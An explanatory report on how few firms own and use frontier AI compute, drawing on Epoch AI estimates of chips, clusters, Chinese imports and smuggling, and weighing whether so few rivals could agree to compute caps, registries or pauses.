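# How many actors control frontier AI compute, and whether so few can agree to limit it

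## What a frontier-scale cluster is and what a compute agreement would limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies train them on very large sets of specialised chips, whose computing capacity is called *compute*. A handful of American companies hold most of it, and Chinese companies follow some way behind. Since 2023, researchers have proposed various forms of *compute agreement*, a commitment by several firms or states to limit, report or pace the compute they use for AI, so that nobody builds a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it. Some of them think such a commitment is unusually feasible because so few parties would have to agree. Others are doubtful because those parties are close rivals, each with good reason to keep going whatever the rest do.

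### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor with circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers and very fast memory beside those circuits. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is the usual standard of comparison. A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s and draws about 10 kilowatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 20,000 H100s therefore need more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. Data centers hold rows of these servers, and a cluster is a set of chips joined by fast network links so that thousands can work on one job. A cluster is frontier-scale if it can train one of the strongest models of its time, a threshold that rises every year.

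*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 large systems, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built from 200,000 chips. The hardware cost about $7 billion, and the site needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Colossus would no longer top the list. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, an Amazon campus at New Carlisle used by the AI developer Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

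Frontier developers need so many chips because training a model takes an enormous number of calculations. The developer feeds the model vast quantities of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights. This work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as many as its GPT-2 of 2019, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The performance of Colossus works out to roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, one chip would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4, while 20,000 chips running at half that speed would take a little over three weeks. Developers pay for this because a model's error on its training task has fallen dependably, along a smooth curve, as compute, data and model size grow together.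 Sastry and colleagues add that developers keep the chips close together because communication over distance wastes time. If training across distant sites became practical, much of the case for compute agreements would weaken, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies toward training that way.

A training run's size is measured in FLOP, and a cluster's speed in FLOP per second. A small cluster can do as much work as a large one does in a week if it runs for long enough, so whoever drafts a limit has to decide whether to restrict the size of training runs or the speed of clusters.

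Chips also differ, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The *AI Chip Owners* database, from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Because the measure covers only peak speed, two clusters with the same H100e can differ in memory and networking, and therefore in how well they train a large model.

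The owner of a cluster holds the chips, and the user, who often rents them, trains or runs models on them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large data center companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). xAI used to be the exception because it owned most of the compute it used, but Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, as the owner of the first Colossus site and Anthropic as the user. An owner who can disconnect the chips has some say over what the user trains, so the number of parties to an agreement depends on whether one counts owners or users.

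### What the parties would agree to

The most common proposal is to cap the FLOP used in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set level. Those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The proposals with the two lowest caps would have banned GPT-4, while those with the two highest would have required a licence for it. The strictest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Two freely downloadable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four or five times as much training compute as it would allow.

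The users of compute would have to sign a cap of this kind, meaning every company able to train above it or the governments with authority over those companies. That list is short at 10^27 FLOP, but it grows as the cap is lowered, and the cap has to be lowered over time because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving even under a fixed cap, through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research, which would bring many more people under the agreement than the few who run large clusters.

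A second kind of rule limits the hardware itself. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid clusters faster than 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Colossus exceeded both in early 2025. Scher and colleagues go much further and would allow no more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips, outside monitored sites. The figure looks absurdly low until one does the division: 16 such chips at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. (They would pass 10^22, above which the same draft requires approval and monitoring, in about two weeks.)

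The signatories here are the clusters' owners, including those that rent out compute and train no models themselves. Limiting each cluster does not limit an owner's total compute, and most compute lies outside the largest sites. When Epoch AI launched its database of those sites, it estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that 13 large American data centers had about 2.5 million H100e, some 15% of all that chip makers had delivered worldwide. An owner with ten permitted clusters could try to train a model across them. A limit on each owner's total compute would close that gap. So would a production quota, discussed by Sastry and colleagues, which would limit how many AI chips manufacturers may make each year. A quota needs the consent of very few companies, or of their governments, but it would also restrict compute that isn't used for training. Most AI compute runs models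 for customers (Amazon's cloud division put the share at 90% of its own workload), so a quota would raise prices for everyone, and chip makers would oppose it.

Registration and reporting are less demanding, since the parties give up secrecy but no compute. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the location and computing power of any cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second. An international chip registry would extend reporting to every chip sale and transfer, which factories, resellers and cloud companies would record in a common ledger. The signatories would then mostly be firms that make, sell or rent out chips, and the states where they operate. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with such a ledger would be an attractive target for spies. They also recall the "missile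 gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure for a larger American programme. Reliable figures might have eased that competition, though the paper acknowledges that more information could speed up a race in some cases.

The last form is an agreed pause or an agreed pace. Finke imagines a cap that rises in steps as the parties become satisfied that the risks have fallen. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy up new chips and adjust how fast it releases them after a review every six months or so. A pause needs the broadest set of signatories, because it has to cover anyone who could take the lead while the others wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next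 country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they show that the time gained by a pause between today's leaders depends on the nearest *entrant*, a firm or state not yet at the frontier that could reach it.

### Few players, or few rivals

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with data, algorithms and talent. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are public, and talent is hard to measure. Compute, by contrast, is detectable, because a large cluster fills a building and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up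 their speed. Its supply chain is also very narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, repeats these properties. It concludes that because the technology is so concentrated, a system for verifying what AI developers do could go ahead "requiring buy-in from a smaller number of players". Belfield writes that governance of frontier AI can concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. He finds the AI chip supply chain narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the goods under international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He says his argument would no longer hold if the returns from scale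 ended, algorithms became much better, or training spread over many sites.

In these passages, "few" does not always refer to the same companies. TSMC makes chips, ASML makes the machines used to produce them, the hyperscalers own the chips and rent them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them. The UN board mentions buy-in just after citing TSMC's share of chip production, and it wants that buy-in for verification. A chip maker's consent to put serial numbers on its products is useful, but it is very different from a developer's consent to stop training larger models. The concentration of the supply chain is therefore good evidence that a limit could be checked, but much weaker evidence that anyone would agree to one. Sastry and colleagues say little about whether anyone would agree, though a footnote says that the spread of compute to many states could make coordination harder,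 citing among others a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Another of their footnotes cites the same 2016 paper for the point that slowing down alone may achieve nothing in a competitive environment, because the others need not follow. The rival claim builds on this point. Suppose three or four developers are within months of one another, and each believes that the first to build a much stronger system will gain a lasting advantage. Each may prefer that all of them slow down, but each expects a rival to take the lead if it slows alone, so it keeps buying chips. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and give the example of Musk, who has indicated that he joined the contest because it would go on without him. States face a similar problem. Competitive pressure may lead governments to neglect safety, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin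 and Barten, 2025) gives this as one reason to prefer international agreements to national rules. The UN board opens its brief with the danger of an "AI arms race".

Both claims start from the same fact, and both could be true. A small group may find it easy to meet and agree on terms, but its members may still have strong reasons to break them.

### The three parts of tractability

*Tractability* here means how feasible it is to negotiate an agreement, check compliance and keep the parties in it. Having few actors could make one of these easier while leaving another unchanged or making it harder.

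How hard it is to reach an agreement depends on how many parties must consent and how far apart they start. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China, partly because an agreement is quicker to amend when fewer parties must approve the change. But even a small group can disagree about the terms. A cap that freezes every company at its current level would preserve the leader's advantage, which gives the leader a reason to support it and the company just behind a reason to refuse. With so few parties, one refusal may be enough to prevent an agreement.

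*Verification* is how each party checks whether the others comply. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into making sure that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden, that all new chips are monitored, and that there is no hidden stock of chips. The second task is easier if few companies make chips. The difficulty of the third depends mostly on how small a forbidden cluster can be, and two parties to an agreement would face it just as much as twenty.

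*Defection* means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute and that none of them can switch off another's chips. They would then comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations. He also expects them to insist on a lawful way to leave, since a state without one may never sign, or may cheat later. He recommends that a departing state give four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data center on record took about four months to build. That notice period would be short enough for the signatories to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a site for them. Nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

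## How many firms control the largest clusters

The owners of compute would have to sign a limit on clusters, while its users would have to sign a cap on training runs, and the two groups are mostly different firms. The main owners are the five hyperscalers. The five developers that use the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Only Google and Meta appear in both groups. A third list, of firms with at least one very large site, has either four names or at least eight, depending on how large a site must be to count.

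Nearly all the published figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets of chip owners, chip users and data centers. Companies rarely say how many chips they have, so the figures are estimates, and some are little better than educated guesses. The datasets also share inputs, so if Epoch has misjudged how many chips Google bought, its figures for Google as an owner and for Google DeepMind as a user will both be wrong.

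### Counting owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. The other four bought most of their compute from Nvidia. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total. The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to SpaceX, and to many other buyers that Epoch doesn't separate.

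Nvidia does not publish its revenue by customer, but it tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks whether each company's capital spending could plausibly cover its share. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8% to Oracle. Epoch assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon because those companies design them.

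Two corrections in 2026 show how far the estimates can move. In March, after Amazon disclosed its own number, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In April, it removed about 1 million H100e, about 5% of the estimated world total, because it had counted them under both Oracle and "Other". Errors of this size could easily reorder the companies behind Google, since Meta's whole holding was only a little over twice the amount removed in April.

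Outside investors or the builder of a data center may own part of it through a joint venture, as they will at Hyperion, a huge site that Meta is building. Epoch AI informally assigns such compute to the technology company that controls it, and warns against using the figures to value anyone's assets. This is probably the right choice for a compute agreement, because what matters is who decides what runs on the chips, but lawyers drafting a binding limit would still have to specify whom it binds.

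### Counting users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five large American developers at the end of 2025. The middle column shows the median, and the range beside it has a 90% chance of containing the true figure if the model is right. The last column shows each developer's share of the five-developer total, about 6.1 million H100e.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five |
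|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only five American developers, but it believes they had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI had the highest median estimate, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have had more compute.

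OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it has disclosed its total power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling around then. The mix matters because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. One megawatt runs about 690 H100s along with their servers and networking. It runs only about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, but each is 2.5 times as fast, so the same megawatt yields about 1,200 H100e. Epoch checked its result of 1.74 million H100e against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which would have rented a similar amount, about 1.64 million H100e, at market prices.

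Anthropic has disclosed nothing comparable. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may well have wanted its rival to look small, so Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch also assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the newest Nvidia chips. The memo gives Anthropic roughly three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, only about 42% of what OpenAI spent. Perhaps Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip.

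The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest, because both are divisions of companies that need AI chips for many other things. For DeepMind, Epoch begins with the 5 million H100e that Google owns and assumes that 69% had been installed and switched on, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, and so arrives at 1.58 million. Nothing that Google has published fixes either percentage. The calculation for Meta is similar. About half of its working chips go to the lab, and most of the others choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX, now a listed company, has disclosed how many chips are in its Colossus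 sites. (Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher median, 635,000.)

These totals cover everything the developers do with their chips, including answering customers' questions. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between customers and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of a model. A cap on single training runs would therefore not restrict most of this activity. A developer's total is also only a loose guide to the largest model it could train, because using all its chips at once would mean taking some away from paying customers.

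#### How much of the world's compute the five use

The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The argument depends on the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

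Epoch made this argument in May 2026, before it had published its medians for the five. Those medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so "under half" is likely but not certain. The 51% is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which start from chip sales. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and AI for video, biology and robotics. An agreement among the five developers alone would not cover any of this compute, much of which is for rent.

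#### The effective number of users

A plain count treats SpaceXAI as the equal of OpenAI, which had almost three times as much compute. The effective number of actors corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five equal firms would each have a share of 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.2, and N is 5. If one firm had 90% of the compute and four others had 2.5% each, N would be only about 1.2. For the five developers:

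0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.222, so N ≈ 4.5

Compute was therefore spread almost as evenly as it would be among four or five equal firms. The intervals are wide, but even if Google DeepMind was at the top of its interval and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, which is very unlikely, N would still be about 3.6. No single developer had enough compute to set terms for the others.

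The five hyperscalers give a similar result. Google has 25% of world compute, Meta has about 11%, and the other three share 35%, so N is at most about 4.4. By either rule, there are between four and five substantial parties, although three of the five firms are different.

### Counting sites

The third way is to look at buildings. Epoch AI finds data centers through permits, company statements and satellite images. It counts neighbouring buildings as one data center if they share a chip owner or an operator, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart. If nobody has disclosed the chips inside, it estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above, and it expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. A few sites are better documented. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the company building Stargate Abilene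 in Texas, disclosed that each building there holds 50,000 Nvidia chips.

The table lists the largest sites of 2026, with capacity in H100e. In the dataset behind its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI treated capacity up to 28 May as observed and later capacity as a forecast. The next column gives the capacity Epoch counted as operating in late November, and the last gives capacity it still only expected.

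| Site | Chip owner | Users | Observed by end of May 2026 | Estimate for late November 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 | 1,475,000 | 1.8 million in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 | 1,019,000 | At its planned size |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 | 818,000 | 1.7 million in March 2028 |
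| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 | 770,000 | 1.0 million, first expected in October 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 | 769,000 | None listed |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 | Below 769,000 | 890,000 in February 2027 |

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is now part of SpaceX. By late November, Colossus 2 also led in power, after Epoch raised its estimate for the site that month from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, putting it ahead of New Carlisle.

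The November figures may be less reliable than those for May. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raises Abilene from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100e on 1 November, the exact date projected in the June data. An automatic process writes these entries from the dataset, so the increase may reflect the earlier forecast rather than an observation. Forecasts can be wrong. Epoch had expected Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by October, but the November estimate is 770,000. In October, Epoch also cut the planned size of the Cedar Rapids site in Iowa, which it speculatively links to Meta, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

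#### Moving the cut-off

An agreement covering every owner of a site with at least 500,000 H100e would have had four parties, based on Epoch's observations to the end of May 2026: Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Google, the largest owner of AI compute in the world, would have been exempt. Epoch's data includes 13 operating Google sites with a total of about 1.6 million H100e, but the largest, at Pryor in Oklahoma, had only 310,000. Microsoft would also have been exempt, with 450,000 in Wisconsin and 370,000 in Atlanta.

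Lowering the cut-off to 100,000 adds Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and the Chinese company Alibaba, for a total of eight owners. The total is nine if it includes the owner of the chips at a large site in Malaysia, whom Epoch doesn't name. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, would have passed this cut-off three days after the observations end. The cut-off is close to the reporting threshold for clusters in the 2023 American executive order, which has since been revoked.

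So cutting the threshold to a fifth at least doubles the number of parties. The higher threshold also leaves out Google, the firm that an agreement would most need to include. If the limit applies to single sites, parties could also disagree about what counts as one. Google's data centers at Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster, all in central Ohio, together had about 517,000 H100e. Counting them as one site, on the grounds that fast links could join them, would have put Google over the higher threshold. Epoch says that developers have trained models across several campuses, though not yet at the scale of the largest runs.

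Two of the four firms above the higher threshold were also close to it, with 510,000 at Abilene and 560,000 at Colossus 2. Epoch expects even its better estimates to be off by a factor of 1.3 or more about one time in five. Inspectors inside the buildings could settle such cases, but until the parties let them in, each firm would have some grounds to argue that it fell below the threshold.

The count also changes over time. No site in the data reached 500,000 until late March 2026, when New Carlisle did. Two months later four owners had such sites, and by late November Microsoft had become the fifth, through Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch expects Google to join them in 2027, when its Goodnight site in Texas is projected to reach 2 million. A fixed threshold therefore brings in more parties each year because the industry keeps buying faster chips. Raising the threshold would keep the group small,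 but the threshold would then no longer limit anything.

Epoch knows far more about very large sites than about medium ones. Its data covered about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and 44% by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The list at 500,000 is probably almost complete, since Epoch looked for the biggest sites first, but the one at 100,000 could easily be missing a few names. Other trackers disagree with Epoch even about the top of the ranking. The research firm SemiAnalysis placed New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch expected it to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

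### Tenants, landlords and rivals

Each of these rules depends on identifying which firm controls a given chip. This is difficult for OpenAI and Anthropic because their cloud providers are also their investors, resellers or competitors, and sometimes all three.

OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI and runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. The chips it uses for this are probably not in the 1.74 million and could raise that figure by up to a quarter. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services until the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, and now receives none. OpenAI probably can't use those chips for research either. For the purposes of a limit on training, they are Microsoft's chips, even though they run OpenAI's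 models.

Firms can also rent out compute that they rent themselves. Microsoft rents data centers from CoreWeave and rents out some of the compute it gets from such firms to its own customers. Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rents, yet it signed contracts in 2025 to rent more from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI is nearly certain that this was OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Several owners therefore buy chips partly on behalf of OpenAI, and if it agreed to slow down, they would order fewer chips even if they hadn't signed an agreement themselves.

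Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic and had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips there by the end of 2025. Google rents Anthropic TPUs and other chips while competing with it through Google DeepMind. Both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell access to its models. In 2025 Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million, 8% of its revenue, as their share of those sales. Google and Anthropic should probably be counted as separate actors, since they compete hard for the same customers. But Google would gain from Anthropic's growth as well as DeepMind's, so it may not negotiate as a pure rival. Counting the two as a single actor would lower the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1.

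In May 2026 Anthropic also began renting compute from SpaceX, the parent company of its competitor SpaceXAI. It rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google then signed a contract for 110,000 chips from October at $920 million a month, and the start-up Reflection AI rented a smaller amount. Google's price is more than $11 per chip per hour, while long contracts for comparable chips cost about $4 in August 2025. This suggests that Google was short of compute even though it owns more than any other company.

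At the end of 2025, SpaceX was a developer that used nearly all the compute it owned. A year later, its two Colossus sites had about 1.75 million H100e, as much as OpenAI had used in total at the end of 2025. SpaceX was renting a sizeable part of that capacity to two of SpaceXAI's competitors, so a count of owners made in late 2026 would have to include it.

Anthropic does not appear in any count of owners. Yet the four sites where Epoch lists it as the only user (Colossus 1, New Carlisle and two other Amazon campuses) had about 1.35 million H100e by May 2026, more than Epoch's estimate of all the compute Anthropic used five months earlier. Anthropic may become an owner too, since it reportedly planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

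Microsoft and Amazon are among the four largest owners, and both train large models in their own laboratories. Epoch AI considers those laboratories much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes that they use much less compute, but it has no estimate for either. Leaving the two companies out of a cap on training would be risky, because they could catch up without new chips by taking back compute from their tenants as contracts end. Microsoft already uses part of both Fairwater sites, and Epoch lists it as the owner and sole user of an extension at Abilene that should reach 1.5 million H100e in late 2027.

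An agreement covering both owners and users would therefore need eight firms: the five hyperscalers, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are already included because they belong to two of the hyperscalers. CoreWeave would be the ninth if the agreement had to cover every large firm that rents out compute. The number is still small, but it is nearly twice what either list gives alone, and the added firms have different interests. Oracle, for example, earns its money from AI compute by renting it out and has no frontier model, so a limit on training would lose it customers without protecting a model of its own from competitors.

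The group of users could also shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In what Epoch calls a naïve illustration, the two companies' combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that the industry could build chips quickly enough to sustain such growth for long. If it did, a cap on training would depend mainly on two companies, though other firms might still own almost all the compute they used.

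## Compute in China and other countries, and who could join the frontier

If the eight American firms that own or use most frontier compute all signed a limit, it would still leave out several of the developers closest behind them. Chinese companies train models that trail the American ones by only a few months, with far less compute, much of which they rent abroad or buy from smugglers. Other countries host large clusters that belong to foreign firms. The price of matching today's best models also keeps falling, so some firms and governments that can't afford it now will be able to within a few years.

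### Chinese compute by source

Chinese companies import AI chips legally, buy them from Chinese manufacturers, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates how much compute they got in each of these ways up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
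|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it falls to about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than the 1.74 million that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the compute that Chinese models would need for training and for serving their users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second writer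 admits that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers publish accounts. Until October 2023, Chinese firms could buy Nvidia chips that did arithmetic about as fast as the company's best. The United States then tightened its export rules, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted sales further in April 2025. These count as 224,000 H100e, since an H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters more for answering users than for training. The H100e figure is therefore reasonable for an agreement about training, but it understates how many customers Chinese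 firms can serve.

Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chips. Alibaba's chip division came next with about 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 26,560 and Baidu's chip division with 25,800. These figures are based on the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek still could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and went back to Nvidia.

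#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two separate estimates of smuggling to reach a figure of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure.

One estimate starts with chips that were allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain. The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Epoch discounts these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on a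 similar detection rate for tax evasion, is that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. This gives 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts with the Chinese black market, where reporters have counted dozens of dealers and asked some of them how much they sell. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets 700,000.

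Both calculations depend on the share of diverted chips that investigators catch, which is hard to estimate because smugglers work hard to hide their shipments. If investigators catch 80%, the true total is not much above the known cases, and if they catch 10%, it is several times larger. ChinaTalk's median is lower than Epoch's mostly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

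Trade records are some evidence that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million, though it searched six months of records and counted only chips named in the documents.

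Any compute agreement would start with these chips already hidden. Even the bottom of Epoch's interval, 290,000 H100e, would fill a site larger than Colossus 1. But dealers sold many of the chips in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred, so they are unlikely to all be in one place. Nvidia also doesn't service smuggled hardware when it breaks.

#### Rented chips

American law generally lets Chinese companies rent chips abroad that it bars them from buying. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

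How much compute Chinese firms rent in total is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million. Removing the compute that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers brings it down to about 9 million. The upper bound would be correct only if Chinese firms were renting all the compute available to rent. The lower bound adds up arrangements that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, and ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million is not far above it.

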